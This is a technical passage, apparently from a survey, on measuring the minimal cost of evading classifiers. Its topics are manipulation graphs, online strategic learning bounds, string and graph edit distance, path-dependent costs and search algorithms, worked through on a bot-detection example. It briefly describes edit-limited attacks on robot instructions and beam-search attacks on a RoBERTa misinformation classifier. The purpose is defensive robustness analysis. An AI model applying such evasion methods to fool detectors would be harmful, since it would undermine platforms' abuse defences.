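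On a Twitter-bot dataset, ReVer was compared with checking only the accounts in the training data. For 4 of the 20 groups, the simpler check found no account that could change its prediction, even though one existed. Testing 100 random accounts per group made the same number of mistakes. A defender relying on either check would have overlooked accounts that an attacker could use to change the classifier's prediction. ReVer took less than five seconds on average, but it works only for linear classifiers.

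### Manipulation graphs

In strategic classification, people know how a classifier works and change their features to get a favourable decision. The classifier's designer has to allow for this in advance. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) described the possible changes with what later researchers call a manipulation graph. Its nodes are inputs, and an edge from x to x′ means that someone with features x can present x′ instead.

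This looks like a transformation graph, but an edge can mean something different. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, draw an edge whenever

cost(x, x′) ≤ γ

where γ is what a favourable decision is worth. A single edge can therefore stand for a long sequence of edits, as long as the whole sequence is worth its price. Anyone who has computed R_B(x) for every input, with B equal to γ, already has this graph.

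Following two such edges in a row can exceed the attacker's budget, because each may use up the entire gain. If evasion is worth $9, the graph has an edge from (1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1), which costs $9, and another from (3, 1, 1) to (4, 1, 1), which costs $2. It has no edge from (1, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 1), because that change would cost $11. Reachability within a budget is therefore generally not transitive, unlike reachability without one.

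Zhang and Conitzer show that when manipulation is transitive, the designer loses nothing by considering only classifiers that give nobody a reason to change their features. Such a classifier directly accepts everyone who could have reached an accepted input. Without transitivity, this can fail, because accepting those people's original features creates new targets for others who previously couldn't reach an accepted input.

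People who deserve acceptance can use the same edges as people who cheat. Lechner and Urner therefore count an error whenever the classifier rejects an input with an accepted neighbour, even if the person deserves acceptance, because that person would have to modify their input to get the right decision. The loss under attack does not include this penalty.

### One step or several

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) gives each edge a cost and adds up the costs along a path, as does the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025). Ahmadi and colleagues set the value of acceptance at 1, so if every edge costs 1, nobody takes more than one step. If edges cost less, people may take several steps, as long as the total cost is at most 1.

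In one setting, a learner classifies people one at a time. In each round, the learner announces a classifier, a person responds by changing their features or leaving them as they are, and the learner sees only the resulting features and the correct label. The learner starts with a finite set H of candidate classifiers. In the simplest case, one candidate makes no mistakes once people have responded to it, and the learner has to find it without making too many mistakes.

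When nobody manipulates their features, a majority vote over the candidate classifiers works well, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. With manipulation, it can fail in every round. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a star-shaped graph, where a central node is joined to many outer nodes and each outer node has one candidate that accepts only that node. Any single candidate would have accepted a deserving person who arrives at the centre, because they could have moved to the node it accepts. But the majority rejects every node, so the person stays put and is refused. No candidate was wrong, so the learner can't eliminate any, and the same thing happens in the next round.

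Their solution is to accept a node when only a small minority of candidates accept it. Let Δ be the largest number of neighbours that any node has. The learner accepts a node if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates do, and it can then learn from either kind of mistake:

- After wrongly accepting someone, it eliminates every candidate that accepts the node it observed. That is at least 1/(Δ + 2) of them.
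- After wrongly rejecting someone, it knows that the person didn't move and had no accepted neighbour. The person's node and its neighbours number at most Δ + 1, and fewer than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates accept each one. More than 1/(Δ + 2) of the candidates must therefore reject them all, and the learner eliminates those.

The number of mistakes is therefore at most

(Δ + 2) ln|H|

where |H| is the number of candidates. Ahmadi and colleagues also show that on some graphs, any learner that doesn't use randomness can be forced to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, so the dependence on Δ is real.

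To handle people who take several steps, the paper builds an expanded graph that joins every pair of inputs with a path cost of at most 1. A single step in this graph covers every change worth making, so the same method works, but Δ must also count the new neighbours. If each node had 10 neighbours in the original graph and each edge cost 0.5, a node could have up to 100 neighbours in the expanded graph. At 0.25 per edge, it could have up to 8,200. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is 82 mistakes for the original graph, 704 for the expanded graph at 0.5 per edge, and more than 56,000 at 0.25.

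The number of inputs an attacker can reach grows more slowly with each edit when different sequences of edits lead to the same input. If inputs have ten yes-or-no features that the attacker can switch on but not off, the attacker can reach at most 10 other inputs with one edit, 55 with up to two edits and 385 with up to four.

In the bot account's graph, no node has more than three outgoing edges. If evasion is worth $9, dividing every price by 9 puts the graph on Ahmadi and colleagues' scale. An account with three replies and no verification then has 15 neighbours in the expanded graph, the most of any account. For 1,000 candidate detectors, using 15 neighbours instead of three raises the bound from 34 mistakes to 117. The smaller bound is misleading because it assumes that the attacker stops after one edit. One edit from (1, 1, 0) leads only to accounts with 3 points, so a one-step analysis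 would miss the $9 attack.

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider two groups of people, one with a cost of 0.5 per edge and the other with a cost of 1. The learner finds out which group a person belongs to only after announcing its classifier. The factor in their bound becomes the smaller of Δ² + 2 and Δ + 1 + 1/β, where β is the probability that a person belongs to the group with cost 1. The Δ² term arises because people in the lower-cost group can take two steps. If half the people are in the higher-cost group, the second expression is only Δ + 3.

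### What the learner sees, and what randomness adds

Much of the learner's difficulty comes from not seeing the original features. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the learner sees a person's original features before choosing a classifier, the best possible bound grows with the logarithm of the number of neighbours. If it sees only the changed features, the bound for a deterministic learner grows with the number itself. For 1,000 neighbours, these factors are about 7 and 1,000. A platform that keeps an account's history may therefore have a large advantage over one that sees only the account's current state.

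The number of neighbours can also make a problem look harder than it is. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) defines a measure that gives the exact best guarantee a learner can achieve without randomness, for any given graph and set of candidates. In some cases the learner can succeed even when inputs have infinitely many neighbours, so a huge expanded graph is a reason to examine the problem more closely but doesn't prove that learning will fail.

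Choosing the classifier at random can help the learner, but in Ahmadi and colleagues' analysis it works better when people see which classifier was drawn before they respond. If they must respond before the draw, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best candidate classifier can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. When they see the drawn classifier first, the number of extra mistakes becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds.

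Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, give a simple method for the case where one candidate is perfect. With a small probability p, the learner accepts everyone in that round. Nobody then has a reason to change anything, so the learner sees the original features and can eliminate every candidate that would have been wrong. In all other rounds, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random. If many of them would be wrong, the next accept-everyone round eliminates many, and if few would be, a random pick is usually right. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most

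pT + ((1 − p)/p) ln|H|

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and Hutton and colleagues' recommended p of about 2.6%, this comes to roughly 519 mistakes, regardless of how many neighbours an input has. The older bound of 117 is better for the bot account's expanded graph, but for the graph with 8,200 neighbours it exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing, so the randomized method is a major improvement there. The method requires the platform to let everyone through 2.6% of the time and to tell them so in advance, which a bank could hardly do with card payments.

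Randomness doesn't remove the dependence on neighbours in the long run. Let d be the Littlestone dimension of the candidates, the number of mistakes that an adversary could force on the best deterministic learner if nobody manipulated their features. Hutton and colleagues prove that on some graphs, once the number of rounds exceeds dΔ², every learner, randomized or not, makes at least on the order of dΔ mistakes. When no candidate is perfect, they show that a learner can keep its excess mistakes over the best candidate to the order of √(T ln|H|), the same rate as without manipulation. A learner restricted to the original candidates can't always achieve this, because it can't use the accept-everyone rounds.

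All these learners show people the current classifier. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers the case where people must rely on past classifiers. Two standard learning methods can then keep making mistakes forever, even on a graph with three nodes and two candidate classifiers, one of them perfect.

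## Adding up costs along a sequence of edits

Reachable sets and expanded graphs both depend on C(x, x′), the total price of the cheapest sequence of edits from x to x′. This cost always obeys the triangle inequality:

C(x, z) ≤ C(x, y) + C(y, z)

The cheapest path from x to y, followed by the cheapest path from y to z, is itself a path from x to z, so the cheapest path from x to z can't cost more. If either of the first two paths doesn't exist, the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality still holds. The argument doesn't require C to be symmetric, and an attacker's C usually isn't. For example, the bot account can move from (1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1) for $9 but can't move back at any price.

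A $2 edit therefore can't bring an attacker more than $2 closer to success. If it did, starting with that edit would make the total cost lower than the supposed minimum. So a defender who knows that the starting account is $9 away from evasion also knows, without another search, that the account with one more reply is at least $7 away.

### When a price on the endpoints is enough

Calculating the cost of a change directly from its first and last inputs is much simpler than comparing paths. Kireev and colleagues do both, assuming a modular cost and using it to set the edge costs of a graph in which each edge changes one feature. The modular cost of the whole change equals that of the lowest-cost path if changing a feature by way of a third value never costs less than changing it directly, and if at least one order of the changes passes only through allowed inputs.

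Suppose switching a payment from a debit card to a credit card costs $20, but switching from debit to prepaid costs $5 and from prepaid to credit $8. The modular formula gives $20 for a change that the attacker can make for $13. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues assumed that no such cheaper indirect route exists. When the order of edits causes the error, the formula instead underestimates the cost, as with the $7 price for a verified bot account that this attacker can't produce.

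Kireev and colleagues' price for raising a credit score causes no such trouble. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs one deal and going on to 0.875 costs another, and the formula charges two deals for the direct change. The same is true of any price of the form

K · |ψ(x′) − ψ(x)|

where ψ is an increasing function, as long as the steps all go in the same direction. Their training method covers prices of this kind.

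Their method also allows rates that depend on the starting record, and they warn that making a change directly may then cost a different amount from making it in two steps. Suppose followers cost $1 each for an account that starts with fewer than 20, and $0.50 each for an account that starts with 20 or more. Going from 10 to 30 directly costs $20. Stopping at 20 and starting again costs $10 + $5 = $15. The right figure depends on why the rate differs. If sellers look at the account's current follower count, the attacker will pay $15. If the rate depends on something permanent, such as how the owner obtained the account, the attacker will pay $20 even after stopping at 20.

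Ahmadi and colleagues study a model that deliberately violates the triangle inequality. In their "free-edge" model, a person can move only once, to any neighbouring node, at zero cost. If the graph has edges from x to y and from y to z but not from x to z, the first two moves each cost 0 and the third has infinite cost. No assignment of costs to the original graph's edges can produce these costs by summing along paths.

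### Edit distance for text

In text, a sequence of edits can cost less than a single edit with the same result. If replacing a character costs 3, but deleting one and inserting one cost 1 each, a replacement effectively costs at most 2. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, defined the distance between two strings as the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. They observed that lowering each edit's assigned cost to that of the lowest-cost sequence with the same result leaves all the distances unchanged.

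They also let the cost of an edit depend on the characters involved. Their example was spelling correction, where a typist aiming for "A" is far more likely to hit "S" than "Y". A model of a spammer could similarly assign a lower cost to replacing the letter "l" with the digit "1" than to replacing it with "q".

There are infinitely many strings, but finding the distance between two of them doesn't require a search through the full transformation graph. Let D(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i characters of string A into the first j characters of string B. The last step must replace or keep a character, delete one, or insert one, so D(i, j) is the smallest of

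- D(i − 1, j − 1) plus the price of turning Aᵢ into Bⱼ, which is 0 if they match
- D(i − 1, j) plus the price of deleting Aᵢ
- D(i, j − 1) plus the price of inserting Bⱼ

Filling in a table of these values is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it. The table below is for a spammer who turns "buy" into "bvy", with replacement at 3 and the other edits at 1:

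| | (nothing) | b | bv | bvy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| bu | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| buy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The answer is in the bottom right corner. It costs 2, for deleting the "u" and inserting a "v".

The method works because the surviving characters stay in the same order. Lines drawn from each surviving character in A to its counterpart in B never cross, so one can split the problem at any line and solve each part separately. The method also assumes that every intermediate string is allowed. Deleting the "u" first leaves "by", which is fine because the filter checks only the finished message. But the owner of a bot account makes each edit on the platform itself, so every intermediate account has to be possible.

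The running time grows with the product of the two strings' lengths. Comparing two 1,000-character messages takes about a million table entries, which is easy, but comparing long files is slow. Das, Kipouridis and Kociumaka (2026), in *Metric Weighted Edit Distance*, explain that an exact method with a substantially lower exponent would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles. They give an approximate method that takes time roughly proportional to N^1.6 instead of N², where N is the total length of the strings.

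Das and colleagues' estimate is never below the true distance and, with high probability, is at most slightly more than three times as large. A defender can get a lower bound on the attacker's cost by dividing the estimate by that factor. The method also requires that inserting a character cost the same as deleting it. Das and colleagues know of no useful approximation without such restrictions, which is a problem for defenders whose attackers find it easier to add characters than to remove them.

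Many attacks still assign the same cost to every edit. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) alters the written instructions given to robots and limits the attacker's edit distance, with each insertion, deletion and replacement costing 1. It measures this distance after standardising the characters, so replacing an ordinary letter with its full-width variant adds nothing to the total. The limit seems to represent how noticeable the change is, since typing another character takes an attacker practically no effort.

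### Edit distance for graphs

Some classifiers take a graph as input, such as a call graph, which shows which functions in a program call which others. In a transformation graph, each of these input graphs would be a single node. The graph edit distance between two input graphs is the lowest total cost of insertions, deletions and relabellings of nodes and edges that turns one into the other. *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes* (Limmer and Kriege, 2026) uses a version in which an attacker can delete a node only after deleting its edges, and can add an edge only between existing nodes.

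Graph edit distance is much harder to compute than string edit distance, because the nodes of a graph have no fixed order. Computing it requires matching the nodes of one graph to those of the other, and two graphs with 20 nodes each can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Bülte, Mayer and Müller (2026), in *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem*, note that the lowest-cost matching has the same cost as the lowest-cost sequence of edits if the edit costs form a metric, meaning that they are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Without that condition, some sequences of edits don't correspond to any matching, so a program that compares only matchings may miss the lowest-cost attack.

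Finding the cheapest edits that turn one graph into another is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Limmer and Kriege proved that this holds even when each graph is a row of nodes with labelled edges between neighbours. Such a row looks like a string, but once the attacker cuts it into pieces, the pieces can match parts of the other row in any order. In their proof, the first row contains stretches of various lengths, each made of identical edges, and the second contains fewer, longer stretches. Finding the cheapest edits then requires deciding whether the short stretches fit exactly into the long ones, three to each, which is a packing problem already known to be hard.

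The difficulty of computing graph edit distance depends on the edit costs as well as the graphs. If edge edits cost nothing, only the nodes need matching, and a standard method does this in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019) shows that when the edit costs don't form a metric, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the true distance unless P = NP.

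According to Bülte and colleagues, the best solvers for the exact distance can handle graphs with up to about 100 nodes. Their own algorithm has a better running-time guarantee for graphs that split into two balanced parts when a few nodes are removed. For 20 nodes, the main factor in its running time is about 10¹², compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for trying every pairing. A large program can have thousands of functions, so a defender often has to settle for a lower bound. The attacker has less need of the exact distance, because they already know the total cost of the edits they made. The hard part is proving that no other sequence would have a lower cost.

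### When one action changes the price of the next

Recourse researchers have studied the order of actions more closely than most attack researchers have. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses the same path cost as the transformation graph, and each edge in its graph is an action the person has to carry out.

Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, multiply the basic effort of each action by a discount between 0 and 1, which depends on the person's situation just before the action. In their example, someone plans to get a degree, move to the United States and become a software developer. The degree is half price outside the United States. The job is 25% cheaper for someone who has either the degree or a home in the United States, and 50% cheaper for someone with both. Two of the possible orders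 come out as follows:

| Order | Discount on the degree | Discount on the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, job, degree | none | 25% | 27.5 |
| Degree, move, job | 50% | 50% | 22.5 |

Both orders lead to the same final situation, and the other four orders of these actions all cost more than 22.5. A cost based only on the starting and final situations would be the same whichever order the person used.

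Naumann and Ntoutsi also describe someone who cuts their working hours to study and later restores them. The first and last records may show the same hours, even though the plan included a reduction. Their method adds such a step only if it lowers the plan's total cost.

In De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, changing feature k costs

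wₖ |sₖ′ − sₖ| + Σ wⱼₖ sⱼ

where the sum covers the features j that affect how hard it is to change k. In their example, two features both start at 1 and the person wants to raise both to 2. From the starting point, the first change costs 1 and the second costs 1.5, or 2.5 together. But the first change increases the price of the second to 2.5, so making them in that order costs 3.5. In the reverse order, the total is 2.5.

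De Toni and colleagues learn the weights by asking each person to choose between plans. The resulting plans cost up to 50% less than those from methods that assume everyone has the same costs. A defender probably can't survey attackers this way, but the difference suggests that one person's real costs can be far from the average.

A cost calculated only from the start and end points can be too high when an edit has side effects. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) counts only the changes that a person makes directly. If someone changes jobs and their salary rises as a result, only the job change adds to the cost, whereas a modular formula, which adds up a separate cost for each changed feature, would count both. Likewise, when the owner of a bot account buys a reply, a stored total also goes up without a second payment.

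An ordinary transformation graph can represent all of these examples, even though the order of actions matters, because the cost of each action depends only on the state it starts from.

### Fees, discounts and deadlines

An ordinary graph isn't enough when the price depends on how the attacker reached the current input. Suppose the seller of replies replaces the $2 price per reply with a $3 set-up fee plus $1 per reply. Six replies now cost $3 + $6 = $9, while two replies and verification cost $3 + $2 + $5 = $10, so replies alone become the cheapest attack. A defender who recorded only the $1 price would calculate a minimal adversarial cost of $6. A defender who bought a single reply to find out the price would be billed $4, and would get $13 by assuming that every reply costs that much.

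An account doesn't always show whether its owner has paid the fee. If it has three replies, the owner may have bought two of them or had all three from the start. We can record the payment in each node by writing the account as (r, b, v, s), where s is 1 if the owner has paid the fee and 0 if not. Paying the fee is then a $3 edge from s = 0 to s = 1, and the $1 edges for replies exist only where s = 1. The total cost is again a sum over edges, but the graph has up to twice as many nodes.

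Leaving out this fact can make a search miss the cheapest path. Suppose the old seller, who charges $2 a reply, stays in business alongside the new one:

| Replies bought | Cheapest without the fee | Cheapest with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 | $5 |
| 3 | $6 | $6 |
| 6 | $12 | $9 |

A program that keeps only the cheapest way of reaching each account will discard the new seller's offer after the first reply, because at that point it costs $4 and the alternative costs $2. It will do the same at every later account and return a total of $12 for six replies. If the node includes s, the program keeps both versions of each account and finds the $9 route.

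With a bulk discount, the price of the next reply depends on how many the owner has already bought, so each node has to store that number rather than a yes-or-no fact. If an attacker might buy up to 100 replies, the graph needs up to 101 copies of each account. *Optimal Approximation Algorithms for Multi-agent Combinatorial Problems with Discounted Price Functions* (Goel, Tripathi and Wang, 2009) studies shortest paths and related problems in which buying more lowers the price of the next unit. It concentrates on a simple class of discounts because, with more general ones, efficient methods can't get close to the best answer for many of these problems.

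If there is a deadline, each node must record the time elapsed. Suppose each purchase of replies or likes takes a day, verification takes five days, and the owner needs the account within six days. At the original prices, two replies and verification still cost $9, but they take seven days and miss the deadline. Six replies take six days, so the minimal adversarial cost rises to $12. The node must also record the date if prices change with the calendar, as those of messaging accounts do before elections.

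*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) uses this construction for journeys whose travel times depend on the departure time. Each node pairs a place with a time, and an ordinary shortest-path method then finds the fastest route. The new graph can be far larger than the original, or even infinite if times can take any value. Rounding times to whole days keeps its size manageable. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) instead counts the time an action needs to take effect as part of its cost. This avoids a hard deadline, but the user has to decide how much each day adds to the cost.

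Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have the same problem when a reward depends on past events. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes the standard solution, which pairs each original state with the state of a small machine that tracks the relevant events. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), the number of states in this machine grows only in proportion to the length of the rule it tracks.

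Storing the whole history would also work, but *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the length of the history. With three kinds of edit, there are 59,049 possible histories of ten edits. Tracking the set-up fee requires only one yes-or-no fact about the history. But each such fact can double the number of copies needed of every account, so ten sellers with a fee each would require up to 1,024 copies.

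Ahmadi and colleagues' free-edge model also fits into this scheme. Each node records whether the person has already moved, and only nodes where the person hasn't moved have outgoing edges. The triangle inequality holds in the enlarged graph, even though it fails for the original inputs.

### The dearest edit and the risk of detection

Adding up costs makes sense for money, because a dollar spent on one edit isn't available for the next. But attackers don't use up skill by exercising it, and an attacker who can do the hardest step can usually do the easier ones too. *ATM* (2023) analyses attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack on a system into basic steps. One of its measures, "min skill", rates each attack by its hardest step and then picks the attack with the lowest rating.

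The same rule suits a limit on single payments. If the owner of the bot account has a stolen card that allows purchases of up to $4 each, they can buy any number of replies but can't pay for verification.

Detection calls for multiplication. Suppose the platform has a 5% chance of catching each reply and a 30% chance of catching a fraudulent verification, and these chances are independent. The probability of getting through a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of getting through each edit. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each edge gets the weight

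w = −ln(1 − p)

where p is the chance of detection. A reply then weighs about 0.051 and verification about 0.357, and the path with the lowest total is the one most likely to escape. The three measures disagree about which route is better:

| Route | Total price | Dearest edit | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six replies | $12 | $2 | 73.5% |
| Two replies, then verification | $9 | $5 | 63.2% |

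An attacker who cares more about keeping the account than about the total price will buy replies, while a defender who considers only the total price will expect the verification route.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) treats such measures as versions of one calculation, with one operation to combine the steps of an attack and another to choose between attacks. For the fastest attack, these are addition and the minimum, and for the most probable one, multiplication and the maximum. In both cases, if one of two partial attacks is better, it remains better whatever steps follow, so a program can safely discard the other. This property did not hold for the two sellers of replies until the node recorded the fee.

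Adding each edit's expected loss to its price overstates the attacker's total cost, because the owner can lose the account only once. If the owner values the account at $100, this method adds $5 to the price of each reply and $30 to the price of verification. Over six replies, it adds $30, but the chance of losing the account is 26.5%, so the true expected loss is about $26. For the verification route, the method gives an expected loss of $40, while the true figure is about $37.

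Independence is often doubtful as well. If all six replies come from one seller and the platform either recognises that seller's work or doesn't, the chance of escaping detection could be close to 95%. If a burst of replies attracts attention, each one may be riskier than the last, and the node has to include the number of replies the owner has bought recently.

Researchers who study smuggling face similar choices. In *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018), the cost of each leg of a route can represent either the smuggler's effort or a probability of detection. According to *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009), smugglers often don't know these costs, so the least-cost path may not predict their route well. The cost of that path is still a lower limit on the cost of a successful attempt.

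## Finding the cheapest successful modification

Listing every account reachable for $9 was enough to find the bot account's minimal adversarial cost. A real detector has too many features for that, so the defender needs a search that finds the cheapest attack without checking every input.

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial cost, because the minimum can't exceed the cost of that attack. A proof that no successful attack exists below some cost gives a lower bound. The defender knows the exact minimum only when the two bounds are equal. A defender who mistakes an upper bound for the exact minimum overestimates the detector's robustness.

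### One procedure with different scores

Kulynych and colleagues treat the common search methods as versions of one procedure, best-first search. It keeps a queue of inputs, which at first contains only the original, and repeats these steps:

- Remove the input with the lowest score from the queue.
- Stop if the classifier gets this input wrong.
- Otherwise expand it, which means adding every input that is one edit away. If two routes lead to the same input, keep the cheaper one.

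Write g for the amount spent to reach an input and h for an estimate of the amount still needed. The methods differ in how they compute the score and how many inputs they keep:

| Search | Score | Inputs kept | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | g | all | the exact cost |
| A* | g + h | all | the exact cost, if h is never too high |
| Weighted A* | g + εh, with ε above 1 | all | a cost at most ε times the minimum, if h is never too high |
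| Beam search | any | the best B | an upper bound |
| Greedy search (hill climbing) | any | the best one | an upper bound |

*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes weighted search with g multiplied by a number λ below 1, instead of the heuristic multiplied by ε. Setting λ to 0.5 ranks inputs in the same order as setting ε to 2.

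In all of these scores, g must be the total cost of every edit since the start. Kulynych and colleagues' summary of the scores lists only the cost of the latest edit, probably as shorthand. If uniform-cost search followed that summary literally, it would add one $2 reply after another and return the $12 attack.

A correct uniform-cost search explores the bot account's graph in order of cost. It expands all 10 accounts that cost $8 or less, then removes the verified account (3, 1, 1) from the queue and stops at $9. Every edit has a positive cost, so nothing still in the queue can lead to a cheaper attack.

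Kulynych and colleagues warn that searching their whole toy graph this way could take 36 years at a nanosecond per node. They base that estimate on 4³⁰, their count of edit sequences, but the graph has only 3,721 accounts, which would take less than four microseconds to search. Search time grows mainly with the number of features. Ten features with 61 values each give about 7 × 10¹⁷ accounts, which would take about 23 years.

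Uniform-cost search has to cover only the inputs that cost less than the cheapest attack. The phishing data that Allagan and colleagues used has 30 features with three values each, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible inputs. The search still took a median of only 0.3 seconds per site, presumably because the median attack cost only 2 units. The costs it found are exact, but it stopped at a limit of 18 units. In one test, they kept eight features, mostly slow to change, and ruled out the most expensive improvements. Between 17% and 19% of sites then had no attack within the limit against the three tree-based models. Allagan and colleagues record the cost for these sites as infinite, but the search proves only that it is above 18.

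An exact search also returns the edits, which show where a detector is weak. With all 30 features and the ordinary costs, three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits in the cheapest attacks. Several attacks can tie for cheapest, and the search returns only one, but breaking ties at random hardly changed these percentages.

### An estimate that never exceeds the remaining cost

A* expands fewer inputs because it uses h, an estimate of the remaining cost, to favour those that are close to success. The heuristic is admissible if h never exceeds the true remaining cost. If h were too high for an input on the lowest-cost route, A* could return a higher-cost attack before expanding that input.

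For a linear detector, the distance to the decision boundary is such an estimate. Let f(x) = w · x + b be the detector's score measured from its threshold, so that an attack succeeds when f reaches 0. Suppose that the price of an edit is the norm of the change it makes. A successful attack changes the input by some total amount δ, and this change has to make up the whole shortfall:

|w · δ| ≥ |f(x)|

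The dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*, is the largest change in score that one unit of cost can buy. So

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖* ‖δ‖

Combining the two gives

‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

By the triangle inequality, a sequence of edits costs at least as much as the norm of its total change. This lower bound is therefore an admissible heuristic. It ignores preconditions and allows fractions of an edit, but both simplifications can only lower the estimated cost of an attack.

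For the bot account, each feature's price weights the norm. Its dual norm is the best ratio of points to dollars among the edits, which is 1, from verification's five points for $5. Each missing point therefore costs at least $1, and h is simply the number of missing points. A* then runs as follows:

| Step | Account | Spent (g) | Points missing (h) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
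| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Stop | (3, 1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A* expands four accounts and uniform-cost search expands 10 when both break ties in the goal's favour. If they break ties the other way, the counts are six and 12.

The successful account enters the queue at step 3, but the search can't stop there because the account with an extra batch of likes still has a score of 8, which doesn't rule out an $8 attack. The search must expand that account to prove that $9 is the minimum.

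A* is useful even if it runs out of time, because the lowest score in the queue is always a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest successful attack. After two steps, that score is 8, so the attack must cost at least $8, while uniform-cost search gives a lower bound of only $3 after the same number of steps.

If an attacker wants the classifier to be confident in the wrong answer, the numerator should be the distance from f(x) to the value that gives the desired confidence. For 75% confidence in a logistic regression, that value is ln 3, or about 1.1, on the far side of the threshold. Using |f(x)| instead can overestimate the remaining cost, because |f(x)| starts rising again once f(x) crosses 0.

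### Why the formula fails for curved models

A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere. For other models, Kulynych and colleagues tried replacing the weights with the gradient at the current input:

h(x) ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖*

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the model as linear around x. It can overestimate the remaining cost because the score may change faster farther from x. Suppose an input is 6 points short, and the score rises by 1 point for the first dollar spent and by 5 points for each dollar after that. The formula gives $6, but the attack costs $2.

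A safe estimate needs a limit on how fast the score can change anywhere between the input and the boundary. Kulynych and colleagues note that existing methods for computing such limits apply only to norm-based costs and take much longer than the linear formula.

In their one test of the approximation, against a support vector machine with a curved boundary, every attack found had the minimal cost. They confirmed this with uniform-cost search, since the approximation alone could not establish it. Computing the gradients took so long that the search was no faster overall unless they weighted the estimate by more than 2.

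Another option is to learn the estimate. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) trains a neural network to underestimate the remaining cost and checks on validation data that it does. Its experiments were on puzzles, including the 8-puzzle and a 2 × 2 Rubik's cube. The network could still overestimate in cases outside the validation data, so an attack found with such a heuristic gives a defender only an upper bound on the minimum cost.

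### When greedy search overpays

A greedy search that always picks the modification with the most points per dollar happens to find the best attack on the bot account. It picks two replies, at half a point per dollar, and then verification, which has become available at one point per dollar.

Now suppose verification requires two batches of likes instead of three replies. The account already has one batch, so the cheapest attack is to buy one more batch and then verification, for $8. But likes give only a third of a point per dollar, less than replies do, so the greedy search keeps buying replies. It never unlocks verification and ends with six replies for $12.

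| Search | Verification needs three replies | Verification needs two batches of likes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | $9 | $8 |
| A* | $9 | $8 |
| Weighted A*, ε = 2 | $9 | $12 |
| Beam search with A*'s score, B = 2 | $9 | $8 |
| Greedy search | $9 | $12 |

Like the greedy search, weighted A* buys only replies here and spends $12. Each reply adds $2 to the amount spent and takes one point off the shortfall, which counts double, so the score stays at 12 until the modification succeeds. Buying likes first gives a worse score of 13. Unlike the greedy search, weighted A* guarantees that its solution costs at most twice the minimum. The minimum must therefore be at least $6, and it is in fact $8.

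Beam search finds the $8 attack because it keeps the account with the extra likes as its second candidate. Two candidates are enough only because the graph is small.

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, found a similar failure in attacks on software that infers a program from a few examples, such as a spreadsheet tool that learns to extract first names. The attacker corrupts some of the examples so that the software infers the wrong program. When a task took two corrupted examples to attack, greedy search always failed, probably because the first corruption did no visible damage on its own. Beam search with a width of 32 found every attack that an exhaustive search of the same candidates found. Si and Zhang point out that someone who tried only greedy attacks could wrongly conclude that these tasks were robust.

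A wider beam takes more queries to the model. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) gives figures for attacks on 30 texts classified by RoBERTa, a language model from 2019:

| Beam size | Queries per text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 93% |
| 20 | 1,334 | 100% |
| 60 | 7,152 | 100% |

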